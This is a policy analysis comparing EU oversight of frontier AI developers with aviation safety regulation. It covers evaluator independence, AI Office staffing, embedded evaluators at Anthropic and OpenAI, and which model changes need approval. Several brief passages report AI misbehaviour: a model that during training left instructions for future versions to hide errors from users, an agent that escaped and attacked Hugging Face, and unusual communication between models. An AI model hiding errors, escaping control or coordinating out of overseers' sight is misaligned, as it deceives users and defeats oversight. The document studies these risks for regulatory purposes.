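When the Commission checks whether an expert is independent, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. The expert must declare any interests, remain independent throughout the appointment and protect the developer's secrets.

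Suppose OpenAI paid a small testing company eight months ago to look for weaknesses in one of its models, and the Commission now wants the same company to evaluate an Anthropic model. The Commission must consider the OpenAI contract but may still appoint the company. It must also consider any evaluations the company has already done for the Commission. If it treated those earlier evaluations as a strong reason not to appoint an expert, it would lose the people who had learned most from doing them.

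The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This makes it harder for a developer to delay an evaluation by objecting to the evaluator. The Commission can also dismiss an expert if a change of circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

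### Is the independence test strict enough?

In April 2026 Uuk criticised the draft of these rules as weaker than those of EU agencies that assess medicines and food. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare interests from the previous five years. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations of interests.

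The final regulation fixes one of the faults Uuk identified in the draft by requiring experts to declare their interests. But it asks the Commission only to "take into account" an expert's ties. It also sets no waiting period before an expert can take a job with a developer, so an evaluator could write a favourable report on a company and join it a month later. Uuk had asked for a 12-month ban.

However, because so few people can do this work, he proposed delaying strict rules on past employment until August 2028. For the two years before then, experts coming directly from developers could evaluate models. Only ties to the company under evaluation would be considered, and they would not necessarily disqualify the expert. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert.

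His proposal is a sensible way to build up a profession, but a developer's former employees could be judging their old colleagues' work in the first two years, when the Commission sets its precedents. The rule against evaluators having current ties would reduce this risk, but it would not remove old loyalties.

Aviation authorities follow a simpler rule for their own staff. Under the EU's air operations regulation, member states must keep an inspector off a case if there is evidence of a possible conflict of interest, particularly a family or financial one. This is workable because national authorities can usually send another inspector. If the Commission rejected one of the few people able to test a model for biological risks, it might have nobody to replace them.

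### Inspectors with licences

The FAA recruits experienced pilots to inspect flight operations and qualified mechanics to inspect maintenance, then trains them in its own procedures. The EU's air operations regulation requires national authorities to employ enough qualified staff, keep training them, and plan ahead so that they are available. Pilots and mechanics hold licences, so an authority knows from the start what a recruit has learned.

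No such licence exists for people who test AI models. The European Commission's 2026 call describes ten kinds of technology specialist, including experts in protecting model weights, testing models for dangerous abilities and assessing chemical or biological risks. The AI Office needs several different specialists to examine a single model, whereas an airline inspector can move between operators and find familiar aircraft and manuals.

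Even a large number of licensed inspectors can miss a lot. At Boeing, the FAA needed better-informed audits at least as much as it needed more audits.

EASA also charges companies for its certificates, and these fees and charges cover much of its certification work, so this income tends to rise with the workload. The AI Office has to compete for money in the EU budget, and developers pay no fees for supervision under the AI Act.

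EU law already has another model in the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission charges the largest online platforms an annual fee to cover the cost of supervising them. If the AI Office had 160 supervisory staff, each costing €150,000 a year, ten providers splitting the cost equally would each pay €2.4 million a year. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3% of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion, so the fee would be less than a thousandth of 1% of the company's annual turnover. The same fee would be a greater burden for a young developer, so the Commission would need to scale it to company size.

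If the law set the fee and the companies could not withhold it, they would have little chance to use it as a threat. This would help answer the objection that a regulator should not depend on ten companies for its income.

### Staff per company

The number of companies matters as much as the number of staff when comparing the AI Office with an aviation authority. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said the August safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models. The table is based on the assumption that these are the providers of models with systemic risk. It also gives results for 5 and 15 companies, the ends of the range the chairs of the Code's safety chapter had in mind.

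| Staff counted | 5 companies | 10 companies | 15 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety unit in 2026 (40) | 8 each | 4 each | 2.7 each |
| Both enforcement units in 2026 (71) | 14.2 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Both units if the Commission fills 40 more posts in 2027 (111) | 22.2 | 11.1 | 7.4 |

Suppose the FAA has three principal inspectors for one large US carrier, covering operations, maintenance and electronics, and nine other inspectors work with each of them. This total of 30 is an assumption, not an official count. The airline would then have more than seven times as many inspectors as an AI developer has safety staff, or nearly four times as many if the true number were 15.

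This comparison exaggerates the gap in one respect, because evaluators rarely have to travel to run their tests. A rough estimate of the workload gives a better idea of whether 40 people are enough.

Suppose again that ten developers each release four major models a year. If two people spend ten working days on each Model Report, that takes 800 person-days a year. If five people spend 20 working days testing each model, that takes another 4,000. At 200 working days per person per year, the AI Office would need 24 people for this work. The remaining 16 would have to handle the Frameworks, updated reports, incidents, formal questions and the development of new tests.

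This estimate holds only if five people are enough for each evaluation. If each one needed ten, the testing alone would occupy all 40 members of the unit. Companies may also release several models in the same month, and a specialist in biological weapons cannot stand in for one in cyberattacks. The unit could realistically examine every report and run basic tests, then choose a few models a year for a thorough evaluation.

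### Would 160 be enough?

Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He does not explain how the think tank reached this number, so it may be only a rough estimate. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for at least 200 staff in the compliance and safety units alone.

METR, which tested OpenAI's o3, provides one check on these figures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that METR employs 30 people and focuses almost entirely on the risks of AI agents. The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. A team of METR's size for each would make 120 people, and adding the roughly 30 now in the regulation unit would bring the total to about 150, close to Pour Demain's figure.

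The agreement may be a coincidence. METR also does research that the AI Office could use without repeating it, and the four teams would share software and methods. Still, based on this sum, 160 people seems a reasonable size for an office that wants to do much of its own testing. If the Commission fills all the posts planned for 2027, the two units will have about 111 people, or 70% of that.

### Help from other authorities, and the gap in knowledge

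National authorities do most of the work of overseeing European airlines, so counting only EASA's staff would miss most of the inspectors. The AI Office gets much less help from national authorities because it alone can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). National authorities check finished AI systems. If one found that a medical product gave dangerous advice, for example, it would need the AI Office to act against the company behind the underlying model.

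The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic offered it access to its Mythos model. Outside evaluators can add capacity, but Christoph says qualified people are even scarcer than the Office's own staff. The Commission, the British institute and the developers all want to hire them.

Even with more staff, the AI Office would know less about the models than the companies it supervises. A pilot who joins the FAA knows how to land an airliner at least as well as many of the crews they inspect. A developer's engineers, however, have worked with a model for months before the AI Office sees it, and even they cannot fully explain its behaviour. Virkkunen acknowledged in October that assessing these models was becoming harder and required great expertise and enough time.

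She also said that the Commission had sent the companies guidelines on how outsiders should evaluate their models. The AI Office has only about four safety staff per company, so outside evaluation may be the quickest way to get more testing done. But a developer that arranges its own evaluation can usually choose the evaluator, so the AI Office needs enough skilled people to recognise a weak one.

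## Should regulators work inside AI developers?

The AI Office could learn about a model earlier by placing inspectors inside the company while it is still training the model. Hungary has proposed this for the EU, and Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators whom they chose. The FAA has long assigned a team of inspectors to each large airline. Its experience with Southwest Airlines shows that an inspector who works with one company for years can end up protecting it.

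### The FAA's principal inspectors

The principal inspectors for operations, maintenance and avionics (the aircraft's electronic systems) lead the FAA's team for a large airline. The team is based at an FAA office, but its members can visit the airline's hangars and ride in its cockpits. The US nuclear regulator goes further and stations resident inspectors at the power plants.

Suppose the invented airline with the mountain route were American. In a normal month, its principal operations inspector might review the new tailwind limit and the simulator exercise for captains. The inspector would also plan the next checks, send a colleague on a flight into the valley, and ask the safety manager why too many approaches were still unstable. The principal maintenance inspector would check repair records and follow up on earlier findings.

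Principal inspectors approve or reject training programmes themselves, and they issue the operations specifications, which set out where and how the airline may fly. US law also lets an inspector who judges an aircraft unsafe bar the airline from using it for five days, unless the airline makes it safe sooner. Principal inspectors can't fine an airline or revoke its certificate on their own, because those decisions go to the FAA's lawyers and senior officials.

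An airline's managers deal with the same few FAA inspectors for years. The inspectors learn which records to distrust and which managers give straight answers, but the FAA's view of the airline then depends heavily on the inspectors' judgement.

### What went wrong at Southwest

In 2006 and 2007, Southwest flew 46 Boeing 737s on nearly 60,000 flights without compulsory inspections for fuselage cracks. The airline discovered the lapse in March 2007 and reported it to the FAA. An airline that reports its own violation can avoid a penalty only if it stops the violation at once. The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest accepted the report while the aircraft were still flying. They made another 1,451 flights over the following days, and several of the aircraft turned out to have cracks.

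Two inspectors from the same office disclosed this to Congress and testified at a hearing in April 2008. One had worried about the airline's compliance since 2003 and had asked to open a formal investigation, but the supervisor refused. The US transportation department's inspector general concluded that the office had become too collaborative with the airline. The Southwest manager who dealt with the FAA was a former FAA inspector. The office had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with such safety orders since 1999.

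The FAA proposed a penalty of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. Two reforms dealt with the relationship between inspectors and airlines. Since 2011, FAA rules have barred an airline from using a former inspector to represent it before the agency if that person oversaw the airline in the previous two years. In 2012, Congress created an office within the FAA to investigate safety complaints from its own employees.

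In February 2020, the inspector general published another critical report on the FAA's oversight of Southwest. The airline had often given its pilots incorrect figures for the weight and balance of their aircraft. It had also flown second-hand aircraft on more than 150,000 flights without confirming that the aircraft met US standards. The FAA had let both practices continue because it accepted the airline's argument that the risk was low. Its inspectors did not evaluate Southwest's risk assessments, and the agency had given them no guidance on how to do so.

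The two failures need different remedies. In 2007 a supervisor overrode colleagues who had seen the problem, so they needed a way to bypass him. By 2020 the inspectors had no method for challenging the airline's own assessment, and a rule against changing jobs would not have given them one. Inspectors at an AI developer would face the second problem from the start, because the developer writes most of the criteria itself.

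### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive made the best-known proposal for putting outsiders in AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow the rate at which models improve so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, he wanted each leading developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded third-party evaluators, who would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

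Amodei reasoned that outsiders cannot confirm a company's promise to slow down without evaluators embedded in the company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. He also thought companies should not wait for legislation, because it might take too long.

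In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's o3, office space, company hardware and access to its internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

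Anthropic is developing two lower tiers of access for other evaluators:

- In the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. The nonprofit SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the part of a risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons.
- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, with the same kind of redactions that apply to METR.

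### OpenAI's narrower version

After Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and pledged that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations on 16 November. The table shows what each will examine, based mainly on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

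| Evaluator | Subject of its work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards |
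| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests overlook |

These projects are temporary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months.

Apollo will see relevant OpenAI code, data and training results, and can question unfinished versions of a model, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, technical feasibility or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything simply because it is unfavourable.

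The limits on speaking to staff are more serious. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that managers ignored repeated warnings from a monitoring system. If the engineer is not on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo has to involve the company before the two can have a substantive conversation. Even if the engineer is on the list, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

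Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was now abandoning. He had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

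The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of organisations and for acting voluntarily, but agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge. That seems fair, since an employee can ask a colleague a question without the company first approving the colleague.

### Hungary's proposal

Hungary circulated an informal paper in October 2026 proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to the Hungarian news site 444, the team could join a developer's work while a model was being built and tested, assess the risks, and slow down or stop work on a model it considered dangerous. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, citing Politico, adds that Hungary wanted independent evaluators, vetted and security-cleared in advance. It also wanted national contact points to be used if a company loses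 control of a model.

Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, noted that Amodei had made similar suggestions. But he argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take them over.

The EU has not adopted the plan. When EU ministers met on 1 December, Tanács and others called for more international cooperation on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

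The four arrangements differ most in what the people inside can stop.

| | FAA principal inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI | Hungary's proposed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who they work for | The US government | A nonprofit | Four outside organisations | The EU, as independent experts |
| What they see | The airline's aircraft, records and staff | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see | Material relevant to an agreed question | The development and testing of models |
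| What they can stop | An unsafe aircraft, or a training programme that needs approval | Nothing directly, but they can publish | Nothing directly, but they can publish | Development of a model |
| Begun? | Yes, long ago | Yes, October 2026 | Agreements announced in November 2026 | No |

### What someone inside would learn sooner

Some evidence about a model exists only during training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions telling its future versions to hide errors from users. Tests of the finished model alone might not have shown this. An evaluator with access to the rewards and intermediate versions could look for when the habit began, and OpenAI might still be able to change the training.

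An inspector on site would also hear about incidents sooner, whereas the AI Office has learned of some from the press. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents in which the company lost control. An inspector with access to the company's incident records could have counted such incidents without a formal request.

Regulators might learn the most by attending the meeting at which managers decide to release a model. In a case such as GPT-6 Astra, the Model Report would give the company's reasons for releasing a model that was harder to monitor, but a regulator at the meeting would also hear the objections that managers rejected.

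However, inspectors can use this access only if they have time to read the material. The security specialist Jacob Krell argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. If the developer's staff produced 400 documents a week that bear on safety, and each took half an hour to read, reading them all would take 200 hours, or a full week's work for five of the six evaluators. Krell notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners who rotate.

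### Who would the evaluators answer to?

The writer SE Gyges has the harshest view of the company arrangements, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors who had lived with or dated the people they audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

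Apollo has a similar difficulty because it has done joint research with OpenAI. That research is also part of why Apollo understands the company's systems. Excluding everyone with such ties would remove many of the people able to do the work.

The Southwest case shows that government inspectors can also be captured, meaning they come to serve the company's interests. The supervisor who let the aircraft fly worked for the FAA. But the FAA's power over Southwest came from the law, and the airline could not end the inspections when they became inconvenient.

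A company can withdraw voluntary access, or never grant it. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic had declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute early access to its Mythos 5.1 model only days before Amodei promised embedded evaluators. She accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but argues that regulators should not have to depend on a company's good faith.

Amodei now wants legislation too, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of development overall. Such a law could stop a developer from dismissing its evaluators, but it would also have to settle who chooses them. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own, and a company that can choose between several evaluators may favour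 the least demanding one.

METR's right to publish is the best answer to Gyges. A principal inspector normally reports to superiors at the FAA, and in the Southwest case two inspectors had to go to Congress before the public learned what had happened. If METR's team found something similar, it could publish the finding despite Anthropic's objections, which is a real check as long as the redactions stay narrow.

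### Secrets and legal powers

Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's evaluators because they may also work with other developers. The embedded team is also separated from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, so those colleagues cannot see its work.

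Secrecy makes it harder to rotate inspectors between AI developers than between airlines. An FAA inspector who moves to another airline knows something about the previous one's schedules and costs, but an evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic might know how OpenAI trained its best model. The AI Office could reduce this danger by having inspectors spend a year in Brussels between companies, reviewing Model Reports and training new staff. Much of what they knew would be out of date by the time they joined another developer.

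The AI Office could not start such a programme on its own authority, because the Commission has no right to enter a developer's offices. A permanent desk there would require the company's consent or a new law. Hungary's team would need even more legal authority, because it could stop work on models still in testing, which the Act may not cover.

Giving inspectors the power to stop development would also change how the company treated them. Engineers might talk freely to an inspector who only writes reports, but be more guarded if a casual remark could halt their project. The FAA has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its inspectors can stop an unsafe aircraft from flying, but the airline can normally use another one that day, whereas a developer could lose weeks of work on its most important product if an inspector stopped a training run.

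It would be better for inspectors inside the company to raise alarms and for officials in Brussels, who would have no daily relationship with the company, to decide whether to stop the work. The officials would need a deadline, perhaps 48 hours, because a decision about a dangerous training run would be of little use after the run had finished.

An inspector's presence could also look like consent. If an AI Office inspector sat through a release meeting without objecting, the developer could later claim that the regulator knew about the danger and accepted it. The law would have to state that an inspector's silence is not approval, and inspectors should record their concerns in writing at the time.

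### An arrangement that could work

The safeguards could draw on the lessons of Southwest. No inspector should work alone at a company, and each should be able to take a disagreement to someone other than their immediate supervisor. An official who doesn't work with the company should review its file every year, in case the inspectors have stopped asking about a familiar problem. The US nuclear regulator normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. A three-year limit would be more sensible for AI, because developers' methods change quickly and there are only a few companies.

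A cooling-off period should follow an inspector's time at a developer. The FAA's two-year rule only stops former inspectors from representing an airline before the agency, so they can take other jobs at the airline. Someone who has seen a developer's safety decisions could be valuable to it in any role, so the AI Office would have reason to make its rule broader. It would also have to pay former inspectors during the waiting period, or recruitment would become even harder. OpenAI's protocols for its evaluators also include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, but public inspectors should not depend on rules that the company wrote.

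Whether regulators should work inside AI developers may depend on staffing. Placing two inspectors at each of the roughly ten leading developers would take about 20 people, half of the AI Office's safety unit. The remaining staff would have to read every Model Report and test the models. The Office could instead place small teams at two or three developers at a time, giving priority to those that are training a much more capable model or have recently had serious incidents.

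For the other developers, the Office could rely more on the companies' embedded evaluators if it could talk to them directly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The AI Office could increase that influence by asking each developer what it changed in response to an evaluator's report, and by requesting the unredacted report under Article 91. It could also ask the evaluators what they were not allowed to see, which Apollo may explain publicly under its agreement.

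## Which changes need the regulator's permission first?

An EU airline must get its authority's approval before it makes certain changes, such as leasing an aircraft from another airline or rewriting its safety policy. For most other changes, it only has to notify the authority. A developer that has signed the AI Code of Practice must assess a major change to a model before releasing it, but it doesn't need the AI Office's permission for any change, even one that weakens its Framework.

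### Changes an EU airline cannot make alone

The main rule is ORO.GEN.130. The UK CAA's *ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder* reproduces it, with the CAA in place of the national authority. An airline needs prior approval for any change that affects:

- the scope of its certificate or its operations specifications;
- the lines of responsibility in its management system;
- its safety policy.

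Other rules require prior approval for specific changes. The CAA's *GM1 ORO.GEN.130(b) Changes related to an AOC holder* lists leasing agreements, cabin crew training programmes and the use of any alternative to the published means of compliance.

Suppose the invented airline wants to lease a larger aircraft for its valley route and replace its chief executive as accountable manager. It needs approval for both changes. It should apply at least 30 days ahead, according to the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.130 Changes related to an AOC holder*. The authority checks that the airline would still meet the rules and may set conditions for the transition. The airline must wait for formal approval, even if that takes longer than 30 days. If it makes either change without approval, the authority must suspend, limit or revoke its certificate, according to the CAA's *ARO.GEN.330 Changes — organisations*.

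### Changes the airline can make and report

The same airline normally only has to notify the authority to appoint a new safety manager or lower the tailwind limit in its operations manual. EASA's *FAQ n.19140* explains that a new safety manager needs prior approval only if the accountable manager also holds that post. In the UK, the airline should give 20 days' notice of the appointment. It must send the new manual text before the change takes effect, and the authority then checks that the change complies with the rules.

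The airline must follow a procedure for these notifications that the authority has approved, so the authority decides in advance which decisions to leave to the airline. Greece's aviation authority, HCAA, lets an airline put several notifications on one form but requires a separate form for each change that needs approval.

Which changes need approval can vary even within one airline. *Change approval*, from the Croatian authority (CCAA), covers the part of an airline that manages the upkeep of its aircraft. There, a new safety manager needs approval, as do additional aircraft types and subcontractors.

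### Amending a US airline's authorisations

A US airline also needs permission to change its operations specifications. Under section 119.51 of the federal aviation regulations, it must apply to the FAA at least 90 days ahead for a merger or for an aircraft type that no airline has flown before. For most other changes, such as adding a destination that its specifications do not cover, it must apply at least 15 days ahead. The FAA can also start an amendment itself, but it must give the airline at least seven days to comment. The change then normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after the airline receives the final notice.

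A US airline could rewrite its safety policy without asking the FAA, because revisions to a safety management system no longer need the FAA's acceptance. An EU airline would need its regulator's permission first.

### When a Framework or Model Report has to change

Under the Code that Samwald and colleagues drafted, a company must bring forward the yearly review of its Framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the document, such as a planned change in how it develops models, a near miss, or a safeguard that users have learned to get around. The review must also consider how the company expects to develop and release models over the next 12 months.

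A company has five business days after approving a new version of its safety framework to send it to the AI Office, so the Office may learn about a weaker rule a week after the company has adopted it.

A company updates a Model Report when it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. This may happen because:

- one of the conditions that the company said would undermine its justification has occurred;
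- the model has become more capable through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- customers are using the model in new ways or building it into new kinds of product;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- better tests have cast doubt on the earlier results.

If the company changes the model deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete them. The five-day deadline and the extension of up to 15 business days for companies acting in good faith also apply to these updates.

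### Models that count as "similarly safe"

A company can skip some of this work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be one that the company has fully assessed and judged acceptable, if the AI Office has received its Model Report. It can also be a model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, even without such an assessment. In either case, the company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

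The company then has to show that the other model poses no materially different danger and scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small differences that do not raise the risk. The company must also not know of any change in the model's design, tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

If the model qualifies, the company does not have to arrange outside evaluation, update the Model Report every six months or publish a summary of it. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, called the clause "pretty broad ranging" and cited it as one reason the Code concentrates on the most advanced models.

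The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the company has already tested thoroughly. But the AI Office only needs to have received the reference model's report, so a poor assessment that nobody at the Office has challenged can support exemptions for later models. If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because users have defeated its safeguards, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. The exempted model can stay on the market during that time.

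### Can the AI Office hold up a release while it reads?

The Code has no waiting period, so the AI Office cannot delay a release because it has not finished reading the report. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Even if the Act allows this, an evaluation does not suspend the release. To stop the release, the Commission would have to use its separate power to restrict a model, which requires stronger grounds than an unread report.

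The Office has some indirect influence on timing. Unless it considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company cannot use the 15 extra days. A company whose evaluation results are not ready would then have to postpone the release or break its commitment. But once the company has delivered a complete report, it can release the model the same day.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

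Suppose the invented airline's safety policy promises to suspend the valley route whenever more than 5% of approaches are unstable, but its managers decide to keep flying above that limit as long as a rival airline does. In the EU, they would need approval to change the policy. They might argue that they had changed only their method of accepting risks, which is not on the list in ORO.GEN.130, but an authority would probably regard the public promise as part of the safety policy. In the United States, they would not need the FAA's acceptance.

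An EU authority might still approve the new policy. It has to judge whether the airline would comply with the rules, and no rule requires an airline to make that particular promise. Prior approval would force the managers to explain the change before making it, but might not stop them from dropping the promise. Needing permission to withdraw promises could also discourage companies from making ambitious ones.

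The February rewrite may not have changed the Framework that Anthropic gives the AI Office. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with a Californian law, and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Outsiders cannot easily check how its Framework under the Code relates to either document, because the AI Office receives Frameworks confidentially. Anthropic would have had to send the Office the new version with an explanation if the Framework included the pledge, but otherwise may have had nothing to report.

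The Code contains its own pause commitment, which Anthropic accepted by signing. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. The Code makes no exception for a company that is behind its competitors. However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and a company could try to justify accepting more risk by pointing out that a rival had already released an equally dangerous model.

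The AI Office should therefore compare a company's public policy with its Framework and ask the company which one it would follow in deciding whether to stop development. In February 2026 the Office could only have asked informally, but since August the Commission has been able to require an answer.

### Does the Act cover models that are still in testing?

The rules on changes apply only if the Act covers the model. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying explains why it may not cover an unreleased model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A "provider" is a company that places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a developer has no duties for a model it has never released. Constantin's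 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports that lawyers consider testing outside the Act's scope.

Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, and that the Act becomes applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

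The official's position is difficult to reconcile with the definitions. OpenAI did not supply the escaped agent to anyone, so it is hard to say that the company placed a model on the market. According to Hardwareluxx, the testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that exclusion seems meant for planned trials, not accidents. The official's reading would also make the duty to prevent harm begin after the harm had happened.

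The Act's other provisions give the Commission a better argument. Article 55 covers risks that arise during development, and a developer may have to notify the Commission of a model before training ends. Lawyers can reply that these duties concern models being developed for the market, and that a model built only for internal research may never reach it.

The Commission has a stronger case if the model under test is a version of one already on sale. When Samwald and colleagues discuss a model's systemic risk, they generally count its versions together, including those with few or no safeguards. A signatory that removes the safeguards from a released model for a test therefore still has commitments under the Code. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to a model the Act excludes. No court has yet decided the question.

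If the lawyers are right, a developer can give an unreleased model internet access or switch off its safeguards without telling the AI Office. According to Zhang, investigators found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communication between models during testing in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but let the training continue. If OpenAI had been required to report such behaviour before continuing, a regulator could have had time to intervene.

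Aircraft makers face stricter rules and cannot fly a prototype without special permission from an aviation authority, which may restrict where it flies and who is on board. Some US states have begun to regulate earlier stages of AI development. Zhang writes that California counts the computing power used to retrain a model and that development can trigger an Illinois law, although the main disclosure duties in these laws still apply at release.

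### An example: giving a released model new tools

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code released a chatbot in March 2027. It now plans to release features on Monday 14 June that let the model browse the web, run its own code and work for eight hours without a person checking each step.

The developer cannot treat the new version as "similarly safe", because an agent that can run code for hours could attack other computers in ways that a chatbot could not. It has to do a full risk assessment. It also has to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it has searched for evaluators and found none. Since 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, the developer should start them by mid-May. Its managers approve the updated Model Report on Friday 11 June, and it releases the features the following Monday.

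The AI Office should receive the updated report by 18 June. If the developer is acting in good faith and uses the extra time, the full version may not arrive until 9 July. By then, customers could have been using the agent for almost four weeks.

The closest equivalent for an airline might be landing on autopilot in thick fog, since this also hands more of a dangerous task to a machine. The airline needs approval for these landings even if its aircraft already have the equipment.

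| | Airline starting automatic landings in fog | Developer adding tools and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Trains crews, prepares procedures and applies to the authority | Tests the model, assesses the risks and updates the Model Report |
| Who decides | The authority | The developer |
| When the authority finds out | At least 30 days before | Possibly after the release |
| If the authority has not finished reviewing it | The airline has to wait | The developer can go ahead |

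A customer could also connect the original chatbot to its own tools. The developer might then have to update its Model Report within a reasonable time, but it would not have to finish the assessment first, because it had not made the change. An airline that leases out an aircraft has more control over what the other company does with it.

### Would prior approval slow releases too much?

If every material change needed approval, the delays would be considerable. Suppose ten developers each made one such change a month, and the AI Office took 30 days to review each one. A developer that replaced its models every six months would lose a sixth of each model's time on the market to a single delay. The Office would have to make 120 decisions a year. Even if each decision took two people only five days and involved no testing, the work would occupy six of the roughly 40 people in its safety unit.

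Requiring approval could also make models less safe if it delayed repairs. A developer that discovers a way around its safeguards needs to fix the problem that day. Aviation rules allow for urgent cases by letting an airline report unforeseen changes at the earliest opportunity.

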